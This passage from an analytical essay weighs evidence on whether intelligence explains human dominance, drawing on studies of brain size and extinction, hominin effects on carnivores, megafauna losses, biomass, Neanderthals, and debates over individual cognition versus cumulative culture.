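Large brains also seem to help birds in variable climates. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, used yearly counts of 126 North American land bird species to estimate how much their populations fluctuated. Small-brained species had less stable populations in more variable climates, while large-brained species were about equally stable in all climates. Brain size was one of many influences, and the full model, which also included traits such as migration and lifespan, explained about 22 per cent of the variation in stability.

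The same team then examined the evolutionary history of 1,288 non-migratory bird species from around the world. WashU's *Which came first* explains that large brains were no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones, but birds that already had large brains were better at moving into variable habitats.

Birds can also live in variable habitats all year without a large brain, and *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives grouse as an example. According to WashU's *Big brains or big guts* (2019), small-brained residents need a large gut because they eat fibrous food, which is available even in a harsh winter. They also produce many young each year, so their numbers can recover after heavy losses.

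None of these studies measured control over other animals. When deer introduced to New Zealand survive, their species gains a new range and becomes more dominant by mass, but it may have no power over the animals already there.

### Larger brains and the risk of extinction

The evidence on extinction is less favourable to large brains. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared 474 living species, using Red List categories to measure extinction risk. They tested 36 diagrams of how brain size, body size, reproduction and population density might affect that risk to see which fitted the data. This let them separate any direct effect of brain size from effects through reproduction.

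The study found no direct effect of brain size on extinction risk across mammals as a whole. But species with larger brains for their body size had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both traits were associated with a higher risk of extinction. Among primates, larger brains were also directly linked to higher risk, beyond what the reproductive traits explained. The indirect link through reproductive traits held in the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. It did not appear in 40 species affected by habitat loss alone, but only 11 of those were classed as threatened, too few for a firm conclusion.

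Large brains probably slow reproduction because they use so much energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's body mass but uses nearly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Manuela González-Suárez told Inside Science that energy an animal uses for its brain is not available for reproduction. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* reports litter size as the only clear correlate of brain size among marsupials. In an experiment, guppies bred for larger brains had 19 per cent fewer offspring than guppies bred for smaller ones.

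A large brain can both help and harm a species. Suppose that in a large-brained species 10 of every 100 adults die each year and 12 young grow up to replace them, while in a small-brained species 40 die and 60 replace them. If hunters then kill another 5 adults per 100 in each species every year, the large-brained species shrinks by 3 per cent a year, while the small-brained one still grows by 15 per cent. But if the large-brained animals learn to avoid the hunters and lose only one extra adult per 100, their population still grows by 1 per cent a year. The result depends on whether the animals can learn to escape the threat.

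Evidence from past extinctions suggests that mammals with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. The survivors' brains were 83 per cent larger for their body size. The difference fell to 53 per cent after allowing for taxonomic order, and to 14 per cent after allowing for the full family tree.

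Most of the raw difference therefore comes from whole groups with small brains, such as the ground sloths and the giant marsupials. These animals lived mainly in South America and Australia, where the extinctions were worst and the animals had no experience of human hunters, so it is hard to tell how much their small brains contributed to their extinction. Dembitzer and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that dingoes displaced the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, from mainland Australia partly because they had larger brains. If so, the smarter animal won, but it would have done so by replacing the thylacine rather than controlling it.

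The biologist Eric Abelson found that, among several hundred living mammal species, those with relatively large brains are more likely to be endangered. Stanford reports that the small-bodied ones are most at risk. In fossils of carnivores from the past 40 million years, however, he found that a doubling of brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction, except in the largest tenth of species, according to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*. Abelson thinks that humans have changed which traits protect a species. The two results may also differ because a survey of living mammals leaves out the giant, small-brained species that are already extinct.

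### What brain size measures

Brain size is a rough stand-in for intelligence. *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct, study says* (2016) points out that humans don't have the largest brains in the animal kingdom, even as a proportion of body size. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's, and some shrews have a larger brain for their weight. But larger mammal species tend to have smaller brains in proportion to their bodies, so a simple ratio favors small animals. Researchers therefore use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body, and humans stand out on this measure.

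Some evidence suggests that relative brain size is linked to flexible behaviour. In birds, it correlates with the number of new feeding methods that observers have reported. *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size* (Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues, 2009) examines this correlation. But a species may instead have a large brain to process smell or sound, or to control movement. AI Impacts makes the related point that "cognitive abilities" is such a broad category that a calculator is superior to every human in one of them.

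Better measures might make the results on survival more precise, but they are unlikely to reveal many animals with wide control over other species. Crows are clever by almost any test, but they do not manage other species as people do. In one experiment, they were nervous of a stick poking out of a hole in a wall unless they had seen a person go behind the wall, which suggests that they looked for a cause of the stick's movement. Gregg (2022), in *What's so great about human intelligence?*, argues that most animals get by without reasoning about causes and that it may prove a liability for humans. He has a point if success means survival, but his argument has little bearing on whether reasoning gives a species control over others.

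### The threshold reply

The LessWrong post suggests that the human case may differ from the others because intelligence brings little control until it passes a certain level, and only humans have passed it. Elephants, crows and chimpanzees would then be below the threshold, where body size, teeth and breeding rate matter more than small differences in intelligence. One commenter similarly argues that comparisons between other animals reveal little because they all have low intelligence.

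The reply fits the evidence, but a threshold placed just below humans once we know which species dominates would fit almost any evidence. The reply explains human dominance only if someone specifies what changes at the threshold. Commenters on the post propose weapons better than other animals' natural ones, shelter and stored food, and knowledge that accumulates over generations. If accumulated knowledge is the change that matters, the threshold may have more to do with culture than with individual brainpower.

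Each proposal makes predictions. For example, if weapons explain human dominance, a species that could make bows should gain control over large predators even if it were no cleverer than its neighbours, and people without effective weapons should have about as much control over them as chimpanzees do. Extinct relatives of humans are the closest we have to additional cases, so it would help to know whether large carnivores declined as hominin brains grew. A second lineage that crossed the threshold independently would be much stronger evidence, but there isn't one.

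Even with good evidence for a threshold, researchers could infer little about what happens above it, because humans would be the only species past it. Control could level off, rise steadily or jump again at some higher level of intelligence. The answer may depend on what the first threshold was. If it was the ability to accumulate knowledge at all, a species can cross it only once, and the post's author suspects that getting better at accumulating knowledge matters less than gaining the ability. But a chimpanzee could not have guessed what writing would make possible, and humans may be just as badly placed to guess what greater intelligence would make possible.

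The reply also weakens any extrapolation from the human case, including forecasts about AI. If most differences in intelligence between animals give no control, intelligence above the human level need not give much more control either, unless it crosses another threshold. The post's author considers it an open question whether such a threshold exists and has seen no reason to be, say, 90 per cent confident that it does.

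## When humans became dominant by each measure

We can also test whether intelligence explains human dominance by looking at when that dominance arose. If a large individual brain were enough, human power over other species should have grown roughly in step with brain size. If that power grew long after brains had stopped growing, either something else was also needed or something had been holding people back.

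The former AI researcher David Chapman (2023) states the gap most strongly, writing in *Better without AI* that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". In his account, technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from greater innate intelligence. The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) makes a milder claim in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He thinks human understanding has grown gradually since the first humans appeared, that this growth is still accelerating, and that culture contributed as much to it as biology did.

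Human brains had reached roughly their present volume by about 300,000 years ago, the age of the oldest fossils that most specialists assign to *Homo sapiens*. The braincase kept getting rounder until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the brain's organisation may have kept changing after its volume stopped increasing.

### Carnivores in East Africa

Four million years ago, East Africa had sabre-toothed cats, bears, giant otters and the ancestors of today's lions and hyenas. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) asked whether carnivores there died out as hominin brains grew. Hominins are humans and all the extinct species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees.

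The team used 279 fossil records of 88 carnivore species, 79 of them extinct. They fitted models in which the extinction rate varied with one factor at a time: temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover or average hominin brain volume. The extinction rate rose sharply among carnivores heavier than about 21 kilograms but stayed constant among smaller ones. Brain volume and forest loss each explained the rise far better than temperature or rainfall did. Competition with hominins could produce the difference between large and small carnivores, because a large carnivore depends on a few big kills that others can steal, while a small one eats many small animals quickly.

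Forests shrank as brains grew, and the two trends match so closely (R² = 0.87) that their effects cannot be separated using the fossils alone. Faurby and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons. First, they measured how climate, forest and human influence affect the proportion of large species among carnivores in Africa today, and used the results to predict the past. The proportion should have stayed nearly constant if only climate and forest cover mattered, but it fell steadily in the fossil record. Second, they looked at North America, which had no hominins at the time. Large species rose from 34–37 per cent of carnivores there to 42–43 per cent, even though forests were shrinking worldwide.

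The North American comparison is the more persuasive of the two. Human influence in Africa today includes rifles, cattle and roads, so its effect on lions is a poor guide to what small-brained hominins did with sticks and stones. The estimated effect of forest cover also changed from negative to positive when the team switched statistical methods. Brain volume may be a proxy for another change in hominins. Over the same period they became better toolmakers, ate more meat and probably became more numerous, and any of these changes would have tracked the extinctions about as well.

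The starting date is also odd, because hominins four million years ago had brains little larger than a chimpanzee's. Faurby and colleagues tested whether the link with brain volume began only later, as it might have if it depended on stone tools (about 3.3 million years ago) or long-distance running (about 2 million). A link running through the whole four million years fitted better, though they call the support moderate. They suggest that early hominins scavenged, or drove predators off carcasses, perhaps with thorny branches. Unless something else started the decline, hominins began to affect other species before their brains had grown much.

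Other researchers accept the effect but dispute how it came about. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* argues from butchered bones that early hominins hunted small and medium-sized animals successfully rather than stealing kills, and that rival predators were the first to suffer. *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* dates hominins' access to carcasses that still had their flesh to 1.84 million years ago. Extinction also explains only part of the carnivores' decline. *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness* finds that the number of East African carnivore species peaked between 3.6 and 3.0 million years ago, and that afterwards new species appeared much less often while existing ones died out faster. Competition with hominins might explain both changes, but the models of extinction rates do not test that.

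Even if humans outcompeted sabre-toothed cats, that would be dominance by effect, not by control. *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* describes a human thigh bone from Morocco, about 500,000 years old, with a carnivore's tooth marks. We can't tell from the marks alone whether the animal killed the person or found the body, but carnivores were still eating people whose brains were more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's.

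### Africa's largest plant-eaters

Africa also lost many of its megaherbivores, plant-eaters of a tonne or more such as elephants, rhinoceroses and hippos. *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores* (Faith, Rowan and colleagues, 2018) examined East African communities over the past seven million years and found that the decline began about 4.6 million years ago, more than a million years before the first evidence that hominins ate animals. The paper attributes the loss to falling carbon dioxide and the spread of grassland.

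The decline was gradual, and the extinction rate did not change significantly when larger-brained, tool-using species appeared. If hominins had been responsible, the decline should have come in steps that matched milestones in human evolution, as John Rowan told ASU Now (2018). *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene* supports the early date with a different measure, the variety of body sizes and teeth among large herbivores, which began to fall about 5 million years ago (95 per cent range 5.5 to 4.5 million).

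More recently, Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026) attributed the decline of Africa's largest herbivores to a shortage of new species. *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* models 396 species of African hoofed mammals and elephants over 23 million years. Extinction rates tripled as the continent dried out, but they rose for animals of every size. At the driest times, species under 45 kilograms died out about 15 per cent faster than those over a tonne, but they also gave rise to new species 2.2 times as fast, so only the small ones came close to replacing their losses. Cantalapiedra and colleagues accept that human predation contributed to some extinctions, but not that it caused the general decline. Their model had no measure of hominin activity, so it did not directly compare the two explanations. Even so, extinctions showed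 no bias towards large animals, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to hunting.

These findings are compatible with a hominin effect on carnivores, since hominins could have starved sabre-toothed cats by stealing their meat without being able to kill an elephant. Daniele Silvestro co-wrote both the carnivore study and the 2026 one. The ecologist Chris Johnson told Cosmos (*Ancient African extinctions*) that the result from Faith and colleagues was pretty convincing, but that anyone looking for the impact of early hominins should probably start with carnivores. Dominguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2026) report in *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)* that early humans were at least cutting up elephants, though this does not require having killed them.

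Brain growth may have coincided with rising pressure on a few dozen competing species in one region, but there is no good evidence that it brought power over large animals in general before *Homo sapiens*.

### Extinctions as people spread

The evidence is much stronger for roughly the past 60,000 years. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of the 57 megaherbivore species alive in the late Quaternary survived to the year 1000. The extinct species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Small mammals, plants and sea creatures lost few species in the same period.

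Large animals generally vanished when people arrived or became more numerous. In Australia and New Guinea, most of the losses came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas they began about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and on Madagascar and in New Zealand they came about 1,000 and 600 years ago, respectively.

Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the main cause of the extinctions and find little support for climate as the explanation. Ice ages had come and gone many times in the previous million years, some at least as harsh as the last, without wiping out the largest animals. Relatives of the elephant had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. Severe losses also occurred where the climate had been fairly stable, as in California and southern Australia, and most of the extinct species lived in temperate or tropical places rather than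 on cold steppe. Spores of fungi that grow on dung, which indicate how many large herbivores were present, declined in eastern North America during a mild spell, before the sudden cooling often blamed for the extinctions.

The case for climate as the cause of megafauna declines is strongest for single regions. In 2021 the archaeologist Mathew Stewart and two colleagues compared radiocarbon dates for North American megafauna with dates for people and with a temperature record. They used the number of dated remains as a proxy for population size, with a statistical method that allows for the error in each date. Megafauna populations declined when temperatures fell and had no persistent relationship with the number of people.

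Svenning and colleagues reply that the climate was always changing, so a correlation with it is easy to find in any one region and period, and that an animal's numbers can rise and fall with the climate without the climate causing its extinction. The missing correlation with human numbers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because large animals breed slowly and a small band of hunters could do great damage without becoming numerous enough to leave many dated remains.

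In 2014 Christopher Sandom and colleagues compared extinctions worldwide, country by country. Losses were closely linked to the history of human arrival and weakly linked to climate change, the latter only in Eurasia. They were lightest in Africa, where animals had lived beside hominins for millions of years, and heaviest in the Americas and Australia, where animals had never encountered them. This pattern is evidence that humans caused the extinctions, but also that intelligence was not the only factor. People with equally large brains had lived in Africa for over 200,000 years without causing such heavy losses, so the damage depended on the prey's experience of hominins as well as the hunters' ability.

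Genetic evidence extends the pattern to animals that survived. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 living species to infer their past population sizes. Populations fell in 91 per cent of the species, most steeply in the largest animals, and the declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. The spread of *Homo sapiens* fits this timing better than climate does. However, the method estimates breeding populations from genetic variation, and a population that splits into isolated groups can appear to have changed in size.

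The case that humans caused the losses has grown stronger, and climate probably hastened some of them. But much of the work supporting that case comes from overlapping teams. Jens-Christian Svenning and Søren Faurby, for example, both co-wrote the 2014 study, so the papers are not fully independent.

### The mass of wild mammals before farming

How much change people had caused by the end of the last ice age depends on how many animals there were to begin with. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the biomass of land mammals at about 120 million tonnes (Mt) 100,000 years ago and 90 Mt 10,000 years ago, based on a 2008 estimate by the palaeobiologist Anthony Barnosky. Barnosky called for further refinement of it.

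*Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that the true figure for herbivores was several times higher. One estimate, based on methane trapped in ice cores, is about 800 Mt. The paper's own estimate is about 700 Mt. It assumes 10 tonnes of herbivores per square kilometre across 62 million square kilometres of grassland, open woodland and former steppe, and one tonne per square kilometre across most of the remaining land.

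The 10-tonne figure is the weak point. It fits famous places such as the Serengeti, but a wider survey of African reserves found averages of 6.8 to 7.8 tonnes where plants grow well. The paper attributes the shortfall to farms and fences that block migration. Using 7 tonnes would lower the total to about 500 Mt, still four times the figure of 120 Mt. The sampling bias that inflated the disputed estimate of living wild mammals may also have inflated this one, so the true total may well lie between the two camps' figures.

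The choice of starting estimate affects both measures of dominance. Wild land mammals now weigh about 20 Mt, so they have lost about 83 per cent of their mass if they began at 120 Mt and 97 per cent if they began at 700 Mt. The higher estimate makes the human effect larger and human dominance by mass more recent. People and their domesticated mammals weighed about 200 Mt in 1850, which is already more than the low estimate for the wild mammals they replaced, but they would not have passed 700 Mt until the second half of the twentieth century.

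### What Neanderthals show

Neanderthals are the closest thing to a second test of whether a large brain makes a species dominant. Their brains were as large as those of living people, or slightly larger, and they lived in Europe and western Asia from several hundred thousand years ago until about 40,000 years ago.

At Neumark-Nord in Germany, about 125,000 years ago, Neanderthals killed and butchered straight-tusked elephants, which were much heavier than any elephant alive today. They also seem to have kept the area around the lakes open for some 2,000 years, probably partly by burning, while forest covered similar places nearby. That is more than any chimpanzee has done, and it counts against Chapman's claim if he means it to apply to everyone with a human-sized brain.

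But the Neanderthal population stayed small, probably tens of thousands at most across a vast area, and elephants survived in Europe for tens of thousands of years after the hunting at Neumark-Nord. As far as anyone knows, Neanderthals domesticated nothing. They disappeared within a few thousand years of the main arrival of *Homo sapiens*, leaving a small amount of their DNA in people today.

A brain of human volume is therefore not enough for dominance by mass or for wide control. Individual cognition may still have mattered, because Neanderthal brains had a different shape and may have worked differently. The history of *Homo sapiens* is better evidence on that point. Our species reached the eastern Mediterranean more than 100,000 years ago but did not spread on through Europe. Descendants or relatives of those people did so about 50,000 years later. We can't tell from skulls alone whether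 they succeeded because their brains had changed or because they had better tools, larger social networks or a more favorable climate.

### Fire, farming and fossil fuels

People used land widely before they farmed it. In 2021 the ecologist Erle Ellis and colleagues estimated that humans already inhabited and used nearly three-quarters of the Earth's land 12,000 years ago. They combined archaeologists' assessments with a model of past population and land use, but there is little evidence to support the model for such early dates. Use was also light, since four million people, a common estimate for the population then, would have had about 25 square kilometres each. But hunters who burn grass to attract game can change far more land than they could dig, so even a sparse population could have had a large effect.

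Farming began about 11,500 years ago in south-western Asia. Within several thousand years, people had also taken it up independently in China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and elsewhere. By then, the peoples of the Americas had been separated from those of Asia for thousands of years. People evidently already had the mental capacity to farm and something else led them to start, since a new gene for intelligence is unlikely to have appeared separately in each region at about the same time.

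Climate, rather than culture, may explain part of the delay between large brains and dominance. The last ice age was cold and dry, with abrupt swings that could have ruined crops every few decades, and farming appeared soon after the weather became warmer and steadier. However, *Homo sapiens* was also alive during an earlier warm period about 125,000 years ago, and there is no sign of farming from that time. Farming may have required a good climate, but it also seems to have required people who already knew a great deal about seeds, tools and storage.

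Farming increased people's control over other species more than it changed their brains or, at first, their numbers. Hunters had tamed wolves by about 15,000 years ago, and over the next several thousand years people came to control the breeding of sheep, goats, cattle, pigs and many crops. They could now pursue different aims with different species, which meets the range test for dominance by control. Much of this early influence was unintended, as with wheat, so the dates mark only the start of wide control.

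Our World in Data attributes the huge growth in the total mass of mammals to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and land cleared for livestock. Humans alone came to weigh about as much as all wild land mammals around 1850. There were then about 1.25 billion people, who weighed about 62 million tonnes at an average of 50 kilograms each. Wild land mammals weighed about 50 million tonnes, though that estimate is highly uncertain. The four million people alive 12,000 years ago had weighed only about 0.2 million tonnes, at most a few thousandths of the mass of land mammals at the time.

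### Humans per chimpanzee

The simplest way to check Chapman's comparison is to divide the number of humans by the number of chimpanzees.

The United States Census Bureau's compilation of historical estimates gives a human population of 1 to 10 million in 10,000 BC and about 1.1 to 1.4 billion in 1850. The population is now about 8.3 billion, with a small error by comparison. Conservation bodies commonly cite 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees today. Nobody counted chimpanzees at the earlier dates, and there is little evidence for the often-repeated figure of one or two million around 1900. The table's figure of one million for both 10,000 BC and 1850 is therefore an assumption, with a range of half a million to two million.

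| Date | Humans | Chimpanzees | Humans per chimpanzee | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 12,000 years ago | 4 million | 1 million (assumed) | 4 | 0.5–20 |
| 1850 | 1.25 billion | 1 million (assumed) | 1,250 | 550–2,800 |
| Now | 8.3 billion | 230,000 | 36,000 | 28,000–49,000 |

The ratio has risen about 9,000-fold. Even using the highest value for the first date and the lowest for the last, the rise is 1,400-fold. Most of the change comes from the human population, which grew about 2,000-fold, while the chimpanzee population fell by perhaps three-quarters. Human brains did not grow during these 12,000 years. Some anthropologists think they shrank a little, but others dispute this.

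Twelve thousand years ago, humans may even have been rarer than chimpanzees where both lived. Chimpanzees today are scattered over about 2.5 million square kilometres of Africa. At one person per 25 square kilometres, that area would have held about 100,000 people, far fewer than a million chimpanzees. So Chapman is close to right about numbers for nearly all of human history.

Compound growth could explain why a species that gained its decisive advantage early still took a very long time to become numerous, but not why its growth sped up. Even if *Homo sapiens* had started with a single couple 300,000 years ago, reaching four million by the end of the ice age would have taken average growth of only 0.005 per cent a year. The average then rose at least tenfold, to about 0.05 per cent between the end of the ice age and 1850, and another twentyfold, to about 1.1 per cent since 1850, with no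 change in brains to account for either increase.

The ratio measures only numbers, and in the other two senses of dominance, humans became dominant much earlier than Chapman claims. Long before there were four people to each chimpanzee, humans had fire, spears and boats. They had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago, and by the time farming began they had helped eliminate most of the largest animals on three continents. Chimpanzees did nothing comparable. Chapman's "few thousand years" fits the growth of population and industry, but it is tens of thousands of years too late for dominance by effect.

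### Approximate dates

No single date will do for any of the three senses, because each depends on which other species one compares with humans.

| Sense of dominance | Approximate date | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| By effect | On large carnivores in East Africa: possibly from 4 million years ago | Loss of forest may explain the extinctions |
| | On large mammals on several continents: 60,000 to 10,000 years ago | How much climate contributed |
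| | On the atmosphere: since about 1850 | How much early farming had already changed it |
| By control | Over a few species: from 15,000 to 10,000 years ago | Much early domestication was unintended |
| | Over most large land animals: the past few centuries | Control varies with the place and the government |
| | Over rats, mosquitoes and many microbes: not yet | Whether new methods will work outside the laboratory |
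| By mass | Humans and livestock over wild land mammals: within the past few thousand years, and certainly by 1850 | Few records of early livestock |
| | Humans alone over wild land mammals: around 1850 | Poor estimates of wild mammals at that date |
| | Over all living things: never | None |

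## What it means to say that human dominance is mainly cognitive

Human brains reached their present size long before anyone farmed, so a large brain can't be the whole explanation of human dominance. But chimpanzees have never farmed at all, and the difference in brains is the obvious reason. Someone who says that human dominance is "mainly cognitive" can accept both facts, because the phrase has at least four readings:

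- Necessity: humans would not dominate without cognition well beyond a chimpanzee's.
- Sufficiency: any species with human cognition would come to dominate, whatever its body and surroundings.
- Difference: humans dominate and chimpanzees do not because the two species differ in cognition.
- Largest share: of everything that contributed to human dominance, cognition contributed the most.

Something can be necessary for an outcome without being sufficient for it, and without explaining why the outcome happens in one case and not another. A car needs petrol to start, but it needs other things too. If two cars both have full tanks and only one starts, petrol can't explain the difference.

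"Cognition" is also ambiguous. It can mean individual cognition, what one brain can learn, infer and plan without inherited knowledge. It can also include cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve over generations until they exceed what one person could invent.

### Dividing up a rectangle

The largest-share reading may have no answer, although it sounds the most precise. A rectangle 3 metres wide and 10 metres high has an area of 30 square metres, but nobody can say how many of those come from the width and how many from the height, because there would be no area if either were zero.

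Comparing two rectangles doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a chimpanzee's power over other species is a 1-metre square and human power is the 3-by-10 rectangle, with width standing for individual cognition and height for accumulated culture (the numbers are invented). The human rectangle is 29 square metres larger. If we widen the square first, we add 2 square metres, and raising it then adds 27. If we raise it first, we add 9, and widening it then adds 20. Cognition therefore accounts for 7 per cent of the gain or 69 per cent, depending on which change comes first.

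Averaging the two orders gives cognition 38 per cent. We could instead compare ratios. The width tripled and the height rose tenfold, so on a logarithmic scale the width accounts for 32 per cent (log 3 divided by log 30), whichever changed first. This method gives a definite answer, but it assumes that the two factors multiply, that we can measure both, and that neither affects the other. We have no way to measure culture, and brains and culture have affected each other for a very long time.

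The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general point about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974). He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick doesn't show who contributed more. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued similarly in 1988 that we can say how much each cause contributed when their contributions add, as when two forces push on the same object, but not when the contribution of one depends on the other.

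Researchers often ask how much of the variation in an outcome within a population is associated with variation in each cause. Lewontin shows that the answer holds only for the population they study. A cause may explain little of the variation because it has little effect, or because everyone has about the same amount of it. Living people's brains differ much less from each other than from a chimpanzee's, so differences in power among people could depend almost entirely on wealth, office and technology, even if none of these could exist without human cognition.

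Philosophers disagree about whether one cause of an event can contribute more than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that it cannot, partly because rival measures rank causes differently. Suppose lightning hits a tree and starts a forest fire. If the more necessary cause counts for more, oxygen contributed more than lightning, because nothing burns without oxygen, whereas a careless smoker might have started the fire anyway. If the cause that comes closer to being sufficient counts for more, lightning contributed more, because forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn. The human brain is like the oxygen, because people could not have eradicated smallpox without it but had such brains for some 300,000 years before they did so.

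By contrast, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) argue in *Degrees of Token Causality* that people think about causes in degrees, and that this helps scientists decide which causes deserve attention. Even if they are right, anyone who says cognition contributed most to human dominance has to say which measure they are using. Baron and colleagues accept that one kind of cause can be stronger than another across a population. For example, smoking may be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity is in Britain. But that comparison draws on millions of people, and only one species has ever come to dominate as humans have.

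### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the case for individual reasoning in *The cognitive niche* (2010), developing an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Prey therefore evolve speed or armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences. People get round them by reasoning about causes and cooperating. They can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, while prey and plants can evolve new defences only over many generations. Pinker cites the extinctions of large animals that followed people's arrival in new places.

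Pinker takes an example from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who watched Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon catch an armadillo. They recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, burned old termite nest material to fill it with smoke, and sealed the other exits. When they had dug several holes without reaching the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it so that the others could hear the knot from above. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Pinker notes that the hunters had inherited some of these techniques and improvised others.

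Pinker also predicts that geneticists will find many genes for intelligence, language and social life that natural selection favoured in the human lineage. One of his examples, the speech-related gene *FOXP2*, is now weaker, because in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues studied a more varied sample of people and found no sign of recent selection on it. His prediction covers many genes, though, so it doesn't depend on this one.

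Pinker's theory of the cognitive niche is less individualistic than its name suggests. The niche combines technical know-how, language, and cooperation among unrelated people, and each makes the others more valuable. Language, for example, lets people build on discoveries they did not make. Pinker denies that cultural evolution had a primary role in shaping the human mind. Even if he is right, culture could still have contributed a great deal to the power humans gained once they had such minds.

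### Starving where other people lived well

A year later, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, replied that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. They ask readers to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Winter temperatures there average between −25 and −35 °C. The local Inuit survived in layered caribou-skin clothing, sewn with bone needles finer than the thread. They had no trees, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks. Hunters caught the seals by waiting motionless over breathing holes in the ice, sometimes for hours, and watching a bit of down that moved when a seal came up.

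The British explorer Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice at this island in 1846. Franklin had Arctic experience, a hand-picked crew and three years' food. When the food ran short, the crew abandoned their ships, and everyone died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd's *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation, puts the death toll at 129 and notes that the Inuit have raised children in the region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He sought out the local Inuit, the Netsilik, and learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs. He and his crew survived.

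The comparison is imperfect. Amundsen had only six men with him, and the Inuit of the area lived in small groups, so even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed more than a hundred people in one place. Lead poisoning may also have weakened Franklin's men. But Franklin's expedition is not the only evidence. *Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes other stranded explorers who could not find water or make fire where foragers had lived for centuries.

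The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence, because in their case the same people lost part of their technology. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools but could not recreate them, although they needed them and their numbers were falling. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew again.

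Boyd and colleagues show that copying others can take less effort than finding out for oneself and still leave a species no better off. Suppose that knowing which ice is safe is worth 10 units of food, and that working it out uses up 2, so someone who works it out gains 8. Someone who copies uses up nothing but sometimes gets advice that is out of date. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have checked the ice, so they gain more than 8, and copying spreads. As it spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, and the advice gets worse. Copying stops spreading when the advice is right only 80 per cent of the time. By then everyone gains 8, the same as if nobody copied.

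Culture makes a population better off only if it improves what people know. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can start from an inherited design, such as a bow, and make small improvements, which is much easier than inventing a good one from nothing. Finally, they can copy whoever is most successful. An archer who copies the shape of one good bow and the sinew backing of another may end up with a better bow than either, without understanding why it works.

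This culture is the main reason human technology changes quickly. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, concede that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of organisms with limited cognition and no cultural learning. But people could develop new artefacts much faster than genes could change. Pinker's argument also depends on speed. The two sides largely agree that humans gained power by adapting faster than other species could evolve, but disagree about how much of that adaptation one mind can achieve alone.

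### What culture requires of individuals

One reply is that culture depends on what individual brains can do. Boyd and colleagues agree that flexible cognition matters, and they report that people have tried hard to raise chimpanzees as humans and failed. In experiments where an adult opens a puzzle box using some unnecessary steps, children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones. The chimpanzees open the box more efficiently, but copying every step is a better way to learn techniques whose purpose is not visible.

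In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better on problems that involved learning from others or understanding what they meant. The tests favoured the children somewhat, since the people giving them were human. Adult humans also reason about physical causes much better than toddlers do. Still, the results suggest that the ability to learn from others is an early and important difference between the species.

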